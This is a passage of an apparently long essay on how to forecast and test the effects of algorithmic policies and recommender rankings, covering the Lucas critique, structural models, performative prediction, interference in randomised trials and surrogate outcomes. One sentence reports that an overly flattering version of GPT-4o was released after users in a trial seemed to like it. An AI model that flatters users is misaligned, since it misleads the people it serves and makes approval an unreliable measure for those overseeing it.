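| Proper appeals use up the time that automation saves | None of the eight systems seemed to offer an adequate way to contest a decision |
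| People adapt to the measure | Job applicants fill their CVs with keywords from the advertisement |

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers show otherwise. At present, outside critics have to prove that each new system does harm. Reversing this burden of proof would in effect require an analysis of every consequential system before its release.

One reply is that the alternatives have similar faults. Johnson and Zhang, whose work Wang and colleagues describe, argue that hand-written rules for sharing out housing or benefits tend to have vague goals and crude categories, and that officials rarely test them. Interest groups can also lobby to get their members priority. Wang and colleagues answer that officials could test their rules, and that simple point formulas are often about as accurate as machine learning. Where nobody can predict success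 well, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

Some predictive systems seem to help. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, though a similar warning system in Wisconsin's schools had little or no effect. This mixed record supports asking for evidence first, rather than a ban, because nobody could tell from accuracy alone which of the two systems would help.

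One remedy for the objection about predictions and decisions is to help the people who would benefit most instead of those at highest risk. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, tested this with data from five randomised trials, on subjects ranging from grants for poor families in India to acupuncture for headaches. In most of the trials, people at higher risk tended to benefit more, but risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained. When the researchers could estimate each person's benefit accurately, targeting by benefit did much better than targeting by risk. It usually still did better when they deliberately biased the data, and when they gave extra weight to the worst-off.

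However, that accuracy depended on giving the model part of the outcome data in advance, which no real agency can do. Most of the trials had too little information to predict individual benefits well. An agency with similarly limited data may therefore have to keep targeting by risk, but collecting more detailed records is the better remedy.

Some agencies also want to reach the people in greatest need, whether or not they would benefit most. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) study how much such an agency would gain from better predictions. Their basic model assumes that outcomes and errors follow bell curves. Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off fifth of a population, can check a fifth of all people, and has a predictive model that explains 25% of the variation in outcomes. Their formula implies that the agency will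 find about 44% of the worst-off group. Improving the predictive model to explain 35% of the variation raises this to about 49%, while checking 30% of people with the original model raises it to about 58%.

In the Swiss simulation, with the Flemish queue and the best programmes, providing five times as many places cut long-term unemployment by a further 4 points, while the choice of risk score changed the overall rate by at most a tenth of a point. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. Whether to pay for better predictions or more staff still depends on what each costs.

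## Predicting how people and markets respond

Forecasts from old records assume that people will behave under a new policy much as they did before, but a new policy often gives them a reason to change. For example, Facebook's new ranking in 2018 led a Polish party to make its posts more negative.

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), turned this problem into a general objection to the way economists compared government policies. At the time they used statistical models of the form

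yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, eₜ)

where yₜ describes the economy in year t, xₜ is government policy and eₜ stands for random shocks. They estimated F from past data, put in different values of x and compared the results. Lucas pointed out that F summarises people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes their expectations, so it changes F as well. This is now called the *Lucas critique*. The models could still predict the next few months well, because forecasters kept correcting them for recent errors, but that success was no evidence that they could compare policies.

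One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machines. Hall and Jorgenson had forecast the effects of such credits as if firms expected them to last forever. But a government that uses a credit to end a slump will withdraw it afterwards, and firms that know this will hurry to buy while it lasts. In Lucas's model, switching the credit on raises the stock of machines that firms want in proportion to

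1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital, and δ is the share of a machine's value that wears out each year. p is the chance that an existing credit survives another year, and q is the chance that a new one appears next year if there is none now. Lucas used r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15. A permanent credit that firms never expected (p = 1, q = 0) gives 0.29. A credit that lasts one year and returns after five years on average (p = 0, q = 0.2) gives 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. Lucas thought the true ratio was probably somewhat smaller, because the model lets firms adjust fully within a year.

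The critique's most famous target was the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many statistical models implied that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. In Lucas's model, firms produce more only when prices rise faster than the firms expected, because each firm mistakes part of the general rise for extra demand for its own product. Output rises if firms expect 2% inflation and get 5%, but if the government aims for 5% every year, firms learn to expect it and the gain disappears.

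The Lucas critique doesn't show that every old pattern will break, or how much any of them will change. Lucas thought economists could forecast the effects of stable rules that everyone understands, but he was pessimistic about forecasting one-off measures, since nobody can tell how people will interpret them. By that standard, publishers' responses to a ranking formula should be easier to predict if it stays in place for years than if it changes every few weeks.

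### Working out behaviour from people's aims

The usual remedy is to model things that the policy doesn't change, such as what people want, and use them to predict what people will do under conditions that nobody has yet observed. A *structural model* does this by describing people's aims and constraints, with numbers estimated from data.

*Structural Estimation and Policy Evaluation in Developing Countries* (Todd and Wolpin, 2009) explains the method with the example of a family deciding whether to send its only child to school or to work. The family cares about what it can buy and places some value, a, on schooling. If the child works, the family earns an extra wage, w, so it chooses school if a is at least w. If the government pays b to families whose children attend, school reduces the family's income by only w − b, and the family chooses school if a is at least w − b.

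The analyst can't see a, but can see how attendance varies with the wages children could earn. If a follows a bell curve across families, with mean m and standard deviation s, then

share in school = Φ((m − w + b)/s)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. In the invented figures below, the first two rows are enough to work out that m and s are both 100 pesos a week. The model then predicts the other two.

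| Child's weekly wage | Subsidy | Income lost by attending | Share in school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 150 | 31% (observed) |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 50% (observed) |
| 150 | 50 | 100 | 50% (predicted) |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 69% (predicted) |

So an analyst can predict the effect of a subsidy without having seen one. The prediction in the third row assumes that families treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of wages, and that families in high-wage villages value schooling as much as families elsewhere. The prediction in the last row also depends on the bell curve, because the data contain no village where attending school costs only 50 pesos.

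The assumption that families treat all pesos alike could be wrong, because they might take pride in joining a government programme or feel ashamed of it. Todd and Wolpin describe a rival model by Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago that allows for this, but estimating it requires data from families who have already received the subsidy.

### Two forecasts that researchers checked

In the early 1970s, San Francisco was building a new electric railway, the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART). Planners normally forecast travel with "gravity models", which predict more trips between two districts when the districts are larger and the journey is shorter. These models were of little use for forecasting ridership on a form of transport that didn't exist yet. *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden, 2002) describes an attempt to forecast BART's ridership from the choices of individual commuters.

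McFadden's team surveyed commuters before the BART railway opened and modelled how they chose between ways of travelling, based on features such as cost, waiting time and distance to a stop. Such a model can represent a new train as a new combination of familiar features. The team interviewed the same people again in 1975, when BART was running.

| Journeys to work | Forecast | Actual | Error (percentage points) |
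|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast for BART was about 15%, which McFadden attributes to loose use of gravity models and some "boosterism". McFadden also admits that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it overestimated how far people would walk to public transport. The team's forecast for BART was the most accurate of the four, so the error of 2.7 percentage points for buses is a better guide to the method's accuracy.

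Forecasts of railway use were rarely accurate. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* describes a 1989 study by Don Pickrell of the ten federally funded American rail projects then running. Forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by an average of 65%.

The other test comes from rural Mexico, where in 1998 a programme called PROGRESA began paying poor families whose children attended school regularly. The government had randomly chosen 320 villages to receive the payments and 186 for comparison. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) estimated a structural model using only data from families who had received no money, then compared its predictions with the results of the trial.

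Their model is a much richer version of the one above. Each year a couple decides whether to have another child, and whether each existing child will study, work or stay at home, taking into account how today's choices affect later ones. As in the simple version, differences in children's wages stand in for the subsidy. The table shows the effect on school attendance at ages 12 to 15, in percentage points.

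| | Model's prediction | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | 6.4 to 10.1 | 7.9 to 11.5 |
| Boys | 7.7 to 10.8 | 3.1 to 6.8 |

The predictions depend on which group of families is used, and the trial results depend on how villages and years are compared. The model predicted the effect for girls well but overestimated it for boys.

The model predicted boys' attendance in the subsidised villages more accurately than it predicted the subsidy's effect, because two errors nearly cancelled. It predicted that 77.1% of these boys would attend, and 76.3% did. But it predicted 68.8% for boys in the comparison villages in 1998, when the true figure was 72.5%, so it underestimated attendance without the subsidy and overestimated how much the subsidy would add. The predicted effects in the table are the model's forecast with the subsidy minus families' actual attendance. Subtracting the model's own forecast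 without the subsidy instead gives an effect of about 11 to 12 percentage points for both sexes, which is near the top of the trial's range for girls and far above it for boys.

Part of the prediction error may be due to chance. The analysis covered only families without land, and just one of the trial's three estimates for boys was clearly different from zero. Among all families in the villages, the effects on boys and girls were about the same size.

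Todd and Wolpin then used the model to predict the effects of policies that the trial had not tested:

| Programme | Extra years of schooling, girls | Extra years of schooling, boys | Cost per family (pesos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual subsidy | 0.54 | 0.54 | 26,096 |
| No subsidy before grade 6, 43% more from then on | 0.68 | 0.65 | 25,193 |
| Bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing grade 9 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 36,996 |
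| 5,000 pesos a year with no conditions | 0.12 | 0.11 | 237,000 |

The second programme does better because nearly all children attend the early grades anyway. The bonus, which rewards a narrow measure, raises the share of children who finish ninth grade by about ten percentage points but slightly lowers the share who finish sixth grade, apparently because some parents invest in one child at the expense of another. A government that looked only at ninth-grade completion would consider the bonus a great success and miss the drop in sixth-grade completion.

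Structural models don't always predict better than simpler statistical models. One did in a study by Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise, cited by Todd and Wolpin, that predicted how many workers would leave a firm after it offered them a bonus to retire. But in Keane and Wolpin's research on young men's careers, a structural model forecast white-collar employment better than a simpler model and blue-collar employment worse. Researchers tend to adjust their models until they fit the data, as Todd and Wolpin did, so a good fit to the original data proves little. A good fit to data the researchers set aside is much more convincing.

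### How much scrolling comes from poor self-control?

Predicting how people will respond is harder for social media companies, because their users may not act on their own aims. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song built a structural model that allows for this and estimated it with a randomised experiment on smartphone users.

The model includes two forces. *Habit formation* means that using an app today makes a person want to use it more later. A *self-control problem* means that people use it more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how the two interact:

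minutes today = 40 + 10 + 0.5 × minutes yesterday

The 40 is what the person would choose without any habit, the 10 is temptation, and the last term is habit. Use settles at 100 minutes a day. Without temptation it would settle at 80, so 10 minutes of temptation add 20 minutes of use, because each day's extra use adds to the next day's habit.

To measure habit, the researchers paid people for a limited period to use social media less. In the example, suppose someone is paid to limit their use to 60 minutes a day. After the payment ends, their use rises to 80 minutes on the first day, then to 90 and 95 on the next two. Without habit, it would return to its old level at once. In the experiment, people continued to use social media less after the payments stopped, so use seems to be habit-forming.

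The researchers measured self-control by letting people set limits on their own future screen time. Someone who expects to stick to a plan doesn't need a limit, but the limits reduced use substantially. Other evidence from the study suggests that people pay little attention to how habits form and only partly recognise their self-control problems.

Allcott and colleagues used the estimated model to calculate how much people would use social media if they had no self-control problems, and concluded that these problems cause 31% of use. No trial could measure this directly, since researchers can't remove temptation. *Hooked on your smartphone?*, an account of the study from Stanford's SIEPR, says participants in the payment and limit groups reported being less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to procrastinate. That supports the idea that they were glad to give up at least some of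 the screen time they lost.

The 31% figure is a useful starting point for an analyst who wants to know how much engagement is worth having, but it applies to the apps as they were during the experiment. A new ranking could make a feed more tempting or more habit-forming, and the company would then have to estimate those parts of the model again.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The Lucas critique can apply to machine-learning systems even when government policy doesn't change, because their own predictions affect behaviour. Suppose a lender charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes their loans harder to repay. The prediction then helps cause the defaults it predicts. *Performativity* is this tendency of a prediction or policy to change the behaviour and data it was built on.

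Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the idea a mathematical form. Let θ be a model and D(θ) the data that the world produces when someone uses it. Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the model's error, or *loss*, on a case Z. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that results from deploying it, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. A model's performative risk is its loss on the data that results from its own deployment, and the model with the lowest performative risk is *performatively optimal*.

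In the lending example, let θ be the predicted default rate for a group of similar borrowers, and suppose the actual rate is 0.2 + 0.5θ. The lender first predicts 0.2, and 30% of borrowers default. It retrains and predicts 0.3, and 35% default. The last column gives the average squared error, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0.

| Prediction | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
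|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.220 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.230 |
| 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.235 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.240 |

Each retraining halves the gap between the predicted default rate and 0.4, the stable point at which the prediction matches the outcome. An auditor who compared predictions with defaults at that point would find the model perfectly accurate on average, although twice as many people default as would if the lender predicted no defaults.

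The squared error is 0.2 + 0.1θ, so the optimal prediction is 0, even though 20% of borrowers would then default. Predicting 0 makes defaults rarer, and rare events produce less error. This also suits the borrowers. But the same numbers could describe an employment office, where θ is the predicted chance that a jobseeker finds work and a good score makes success more likely by encouraging the jobseeker. The optimal prediction would still be 0, and only 20% would find work, compared with 40% at the stable point. Optimality and stability are both defined by the model's own loss, which may have little to do with anyone's welfare.

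Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss changes smoothly, the loss curves upwards strongly enough to have one clear minimum, and the data don't react too sharply to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

In the lending example, retraining converges only if the number multiplying θ is between −1 and 1. Suppose an app predicts the chance of a traffic jam on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the predicted chance is high. If a prediction of θ makes the actual chance 0.9 − θ, then a prediction of 0.2 leads to a chance of 0.7, a prediction of 0.7 leads to a chance of 0.2, and the app alternates between the two forever. A prediction of 0.45 would be stable, but retraining on the latest data never reaches it.

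*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one leads to a stable point in a wider class of problems. In the traffic example, averaging the first two results gives 0.45 immediately.

Reaching a stable model faster may not help, because stable models can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. They develop methods that minimise the performative risk directly. These methods rely on assumptions about the loss and about how the data shift. They also need evidence on how people respond to different models, which a company that has only ever used one model may not have. The lender can learn from its records that 30% of borrowers defaulted when it predicted 0.2, but not how the default rate would change if it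 predicted a different number.

### When sellers, creators and applicants adapt

People often change their behavior to get a better result from a system, as when job applicants fill their CVs with keywords. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performative prediction. Some of these changes are only for show, while others, such as studying harder, are real improvements.

*On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi, 2019) models how people make real improvements to their qualifications. In the model, people look at someone who received a better score and copy that person's qualifications if the reward exceeds the effort. The effort depends on how far they would have to move up the ranks of their own social group.

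Two students from different groups each study five hours a week, the median in both groups. Each considers copying a student who studies ten hours, which would bring a reward of 0.3. In one group, ten hours is the 70th percentile, so the effort is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, less than the reward, and the student makes the change. In the other, ten hours is the 95th percentile, so the effort is 0.45 and the student doesn't. A scoring rule that treats the two students identically today would therefore widen the gap between their groups. In simulations, the researchers found that different scoring models can shift groups' qualifications in very different directions. They don't claim that their model captures all human behaviour, so an analyst could use it to identify which groups to watch but not to forecast the size of the gap.

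Creators' responses can also make a recommender worse for its users. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, observe that most recommenders choose the best item for each user separately, ignoring the effect on everyone else. Suppose a maker of chess videos needs 20 regular viewers to carry on. Fifteen people get a value of 10 from the videos and 4 from anything else. Another five would get 8 from the chess videos and 9 from a popular comedian. A recommender that serves each user separately sends those five to the comedian. The chess creator then quits and the fifteen fans lose 90 in total, whereas the other five would have lost only 5 in total if they had been sent to the chess videos.

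To predict how creators will respond, an analyst would need to know what they earn, what their work costs them and when they would quit. Platforms have much more information about their audience than about their creators' costs and plans. Creators know little about the wider audience, so they may not make the videos people most want to see.

Prices can adjust too. Todd and Wolpin's main forecasts assume that children's wages in Mexico stay the same when the subsidy draws children out of work. If employers have to compete for the remaining child workers, wages rise and families give up more income by sending children to school. Todd and Wolpin calculated that a 25% rise in child wages would reduce the subsidy's effect on years of schooling by 15% for girls and 31% for boys. They chose 25% only as an illustration, because they had no estimate of how much employers would pay. A short trial could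 also miss this effect if wages take years to adjust.

### Small reforms and large ones

Effects like these are a form of interference, so an ordinary experiment misses them. Researchers usually vary a policy between whole markets or over time instead, which is expensive. Arkhangelsky and Rutgers (2025), in *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets*, prove that data collected under one policy can be enough to work out the aggregate effect of a small reform.

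Their result covers markets in which known rules allocate scarce places or goods, such as school admissions or auctions for advertising slots. Suppose a college with a fixed number of places waives its application fee for a few more students. Ten of them win places, and each earns $5,000 a year more as a result. Comparing students who received the waiver with similar students who didn't would suggest a gain of $50,000 a year. But ten other applicants have lost their places. If each of them earns $4,000 a year less, the true gain is $10,000 a year.

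The college can estimate the $4,000 before it changes anything by comparing applicants who only just get in with those who only just miss out. This works because the applicants who would lose their places are those who only just get in now. The college couldn't learn much about most applicants this way.

In general, the method gives each person an adjusted outcome, Ψ, which is their own outcome plus the effect of their participation on everyone else. The aggregate effect of a small reform is then

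E[Ψ × s(W)]

where W is the policy a person currently faces, and s(W) is positive for versions of the policy that the reform would make more common and negative for those it would make rarer. Once analysts have estimated Ψ for a market, they can use it to evaluate any small reform, including one that aims to reduce inequality.

The proof requires that people affect one another only through the allocation of places, which rules out effects such as students learning from their classmates or choosing a college because of who else goes there. Arkhangelsky and Rutgers also assume that analysts can see everything participants submit to the market, and they largely leave out applicants who misstate their preferences to improve their chances.

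The effects of large reforms are harder to predict even when all of this holds. A small reform moves the college's cut-off slightly, and the records show what happens to people on either side of it. A large reform might admit students far below the current cut-off. If nobody like them has ever attended, the records can't show how they would do. Analysts then have to rely on a model, as in the last row of the invented school subsidy table. Arkhangelsky and Rutgers suggest testing such a model by checking whether it reproduces the effects of small reforms, which analysts can estimate from the data.

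A company could make many small changes instead of large ones and measure again after each. This should work if people adapt quickly. But if creators take a year to change what they make, and the company adjusts its feed every few weeks, each measurement will miss most of the response to the changes before it.

The result also applies only to policies, such as a payment to new creators, that influence people while the market's rules stay fixed. A feed's ranking weights are part of those rules. Raising the weight on comments from 5 to 30 would be a large change to the rules, so the company would need either a structural model of how creators respond or a trial.

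## Randomised trials before full release

A trial shows how people respond to a new system without requiring a model of their aims. A company gives the new version to a random group, say 1% of its users, and leaves everyone else on the old one. Because the assignment is random, the two groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the new version's effect.

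That estimate applies to a world in which 1% of people have the new version. Write Y(1, s) for a person's outcome with the new version when a share s of all users have it, and Y(0, s) for the same person's outcome with the old version. A trial estimates

E[Y(1, s)] − E[Y(0, s)]

A company deciding on a full release needs to know

E[Y(1, 1)] − E[Y(0, 0)]

which is the aggregate effect per person. The two are equal if there is no interference between people. Even then, a trial that ends after a month measures only the first month's effect.

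Small effects also take large groups to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, researchers who question each person once need about 17,000 people in each group. A large platform can easily count clicks for that many people, since it logs them anyway, but it can rarely get that many to answer a survey. Questioning the same people before and after the change reduces the number needed, because researchers can then remove lasting differences between people from the comparison.

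### When the two groups get in each other's way

Suppose a ride-hailing company tests a pricing program that offers lower fares to a random half of a city's riders. The city's drivers are always busy and complete 100 rides an hour, so each half normally gets 50. When the program offers one half lower fares, those riders request more trips and get 60 rides, which leaves 40 for the other half. Comparing the two halves suggests that the program increases rides by 50%. After full release, the drivers still complete 100 rides an hour, so the true effect on total rides is zero.

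This is interference, and the usual remedy is to randomise something larger than a person, so that people who affect one another get the same version. The ride-hailing company could switch the whole city between the two programs in randomly chosen hours. It would then count 100 rides an hour under both programs. Randomising by time suits effects that come and go quickly. It would work badly for a political feed, because a week of angry posts might still affect people's opinions during the calmer week that followed.

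For slower effects, researchers can randomise *clusters*, such as towns, schools or groups of friends. In the earlier example of a tool that helps each user and slightly harms everyone else, giving it to whole groups of 100 would have revealed the loss of 0.97 per person.

Clusters make a trial less precise, because people in the same town tend to resemble each other and each extra person adds less information. If each cluster has m people and the correlation between two members of a cluster is r, the trial needs

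1 + (m − 1) × r

times as many people as one that randomises individuals. With 1,000 users per town and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about 11 times as many. A trial on 200,000 users in 200 such towns is then as precise as an ordinary trial on about 18,000 people.

Larger clusters contain more of the interference, but there are fewer of them. A company that launches a new ranking in Poland and keeps the old one in Spain has only one country in each group, so it can't separate the effect of the ranking from that of a Polish election. Some effects also cross cluster boundaries. A video maker may have viewers in every town and won't change style to suit just one. To test for interference, researchers can give the new version to 10% of users in some towns and 90% in others. If people on the old version fare differently in the two sets of towns, interference is present.

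### Testing a new ranking in the old one's world

Users of a recommender can affect one another without ever meeting, because the system learns from all of them and creators make what it rewards. If 1% of users have a new ranking, the other 99% still produce nearly all the training data and nearly all the creators' views. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, call the resulting error *algorithm adaptation bias*. They define it as the effect that a trial measures at a given share of users, minus the effect of full deployment once users, creators and training data have adjusted:

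bias(s) = trial effect at share s − effect of full release

In an invented example, creators gradually adapt to whichever ranking reaches more people. Average satisfaction out of 100 is 58 + 6s for users of the new ranking and 60 − 4s for users of the old one, where s is the fraction of users on the new ranking. Full release would therefore raise average satisfaction from 60 to 64.

| Share with new ranking | New ranking | Old ranking | Trial effect | Bias |
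|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58.1 | 60.0 | −1.9 | −5.9 |
| 50% | 61.0 | 58.0 | +3.0 | −1.0 |
| 90% | 63.4 | 56.4 | +7.0 | +3.0 |

After a trial on 1% of users, the company would reject a ranking that would have made people more satisfied. The new ranking scores far below what it would achieve after full release, while the old one performs almost as usual. Zheng and Zhao therefore expect small trials to favour the policy already in place. The last row shows the opposite error, in which a company launches the new ranking, keeps 10% of users on the old one as a check, and overestimates the benefit.

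Zheng and Zhao, who work at the gaming platform Roblox, describe a new thumbnail format that had no significant effect in trials before either phase of its launch, although analyses after each phase found a gain. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format. Changes to ranking objectives also did better after launch than in trials. But the paper gives no figures, and comparisons made after a launch can favour the new version, as in the last row of the table. The cases therefore make the bias believable but aren't enough to estimate its usual size.

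The bias can also favour the new policy if adaptation does harm. A small trial of Facebook's 2018 ranking, for example, would probably have missed the Polish party's negative posts. An analyst worried about social harm therefore can't assume that a small trial will overstate the harm.

One remedy is to train each version only on data from its own users, with equal numbers in each group. This is expensive, and it doesn't solve the problem that creators still have a mixed audience. Another is to increase the share of users who get the new ranking in stages, including one at 50%, and see whether the effect changes. In the example, an analyst could extend the new ranking's trend up to 100% and the old ranking's trend down to 0%, which gives the correct answer of 64 − 60. This works only if the trends are straight lines and each stage lasts long enough for creators to respond.

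### Predicting next year from this month

Companies rarely want to run a trial for a year before deciding on a launch. Analysts can instead use a *surrogate*, a short-term outcome that predicts a long-term one. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several of them. Let S be a person's short-term outcomes and Y the long-term outcome. The analyst first uses older records, which contain both, to estimate the average Y for people with each combination of short-term outcomes:

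h(S) = E[Y | S]

This prediction is the surrogate index. The analyst then calculates it for everyone in the trial and compares the averages of the two groups:

estimated long-term effect = E[h(S) | new version] − E[h(S) | old version]

The key assumption is that, among people with the same short-term outcomes, the version they received is unrelated to the long-term outcome:

Y ⊥ W | S

where W is the version. The link between S and Y must also be the same in the trial as in the older records. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to predict the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

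The assumption fails if a new version produces the same short-term outcome for a different reason. Suppose a company wants to know how a new ranking will change the share of users still active after a year. Suppose also that half of the heavy users on the new ranking regret the time they spend, compared with a quarter on the old one.

| First month | Still active after a year | Share of users, old ranking | Share of users, new ranking |
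|---|---|---|---|
| Light use | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Heavy use, no regret | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Heavy use, regret | 50% | 10% | 25% |

If the company records only how much people use the feed, it will find in its old data that 80% of heavy users stay for a year. The new ranking raises the share of heavy users from 40% to 50%, so the index predicts that the share of all users still active after a year will rise from 62% to 65%. It actually falls to 60%, because heavy users under the new ranking are less likely to stay. The company would have predicted the fall if it had asked people in the first month whether they regretted the time they spent on the feed.

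Approval ratings can mislead in the same way, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o that users in a trial had seemed to like. Companies can test a set of surrogates on past trials whose long-term results they know. But outcomes that few people have tracked for years, such as loneliness among chatbot users, may lack suitable records for building an index.

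### The sleep reminders that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports the results of a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in spring 2022 to get people to go to bed. The platform had 28 celebrities record friendly videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

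The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign, which ran from 29 April to 6 May. When one of these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking program added a fixed amount to the scores of the reminder videos, making them more likely to appear in the feed. The boost ended for each user as soon as one reminder appeared, so nobody received more than one boosted video. A typical user of the app sees about 400 videos a day.

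Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, against 2% of the second. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the campaign group, and overall use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Overall use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference disappeared. A company that looked only at the campaign week would have got the direction of the effect right but overestimated how much of it would last.

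These averages include the large majority of the campaign group who never received a reminder. If the campaign worked only through the reminders, it raised late-night use by about 93% among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the effects look unusually large for such a small change to the feed.

Their explanation is that the recommender learned from the campaign. It had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, and because it seldom showed those users any, it had little data to correct the estimate. When people watched the reminders, the system counted this as evidence of interest and kept recommending related videos after the boost had ended.

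Changes in the feeds support this account. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommended videos was 3.9% larger for the campaign group than for other users. The share for anime was 2.5% larger, and the share for books was 2.4% smaller. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment before the campaign generally gained more. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking boost did not cover, hardly changed. If the celebrities had simply been persuasive or novel, their influence should have faded without changing the mix of videos recommended.

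However, Luo and colleagues inferred the recommender's learning from these patterns and did not observe its updates directly. They also expected recommendations of celebrity videos to increase most for users who had previously seen a moderate number of them. The estimates follow that pattern, but none is clearly different from zero. Habit could explain some of the extra use. People who stayed up late for a week may have kept doing so, and the effect shrank over time, as it would if a habit were fading. People may also watch different things at 3 a.m. than at noon. The recommender's learning is probably the main reason the feeds changed, but it may not account for all the extra use.

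Someone who studied only the videos would have predicted less late-night use, as the campaign's stated purpose implied. The trial showed an increase because it used the real recommender and kept tracking people after the campaign ended. It may even have underestimated the effect, because the platform trains parts of its system on everyone's data, so the campaign could also have changed what users outside it were shown. The researchers had no data on sleep or well-being, so they can't say whether users were glad they stayed up watching.

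### Five feeds designed to reduce hostility

Platforms constantly run trials to learn what keeps people watching. Far fewer trials measure how a ranking affects politics, and most of those look at *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

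In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. They chose three through a competition among researchers and picked the other two themselves. Volunteers installed a browser extension that changed their feeds before they appeared on screen. The feeds of a randomly chosen control group went through the same system unaltered, so that any delay would affect everyone equally. The trial ran for six months around the 2024 American presidential election and included 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week.

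The table gives the effects in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the ranking had no effect.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | User experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
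| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of the parties | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

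On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the change offsets two and a half years of growth. But the initial gap was about 40 points. The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

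The fall in polarisation is less certain than the decline in user experience, which the researchers measured by asking whether people had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection or seen something that affected them badly. The polarisation result is a little over twice its standard error, and the user-experience result is more than three times its own. The 1.5-point change in the thermometer gap alone is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Eight unrelated survey outcomes would give about a one-in-three chance of at least one significant result even if nothing had changed. All five rankings pointed towards less polarisation, but the researchers compared them all with the same control group, which makes their agreement weaker support than it seems.

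The overall effect on news knowledge was close to zero, but knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations among people who were not Democrats. The researchers examined many subgroups, so this drop could be due to chance, but a platform would want to check it before launching a feed meant to be fair to both parties.

According to the paper's title, the rankings reduced polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. The extension recorded only use on computers, which averaged about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and under two on Reddit, so time fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit and rose by 11% on X. Facebook would be unlikely to regard a 7% loss as small. The result for X is more encouraging, because it suggests that a platform's existing ranking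 doesn't always maximise even the time people spend there. The researchers don't know why the platforms differed.

### Why other trials found more, or nothing

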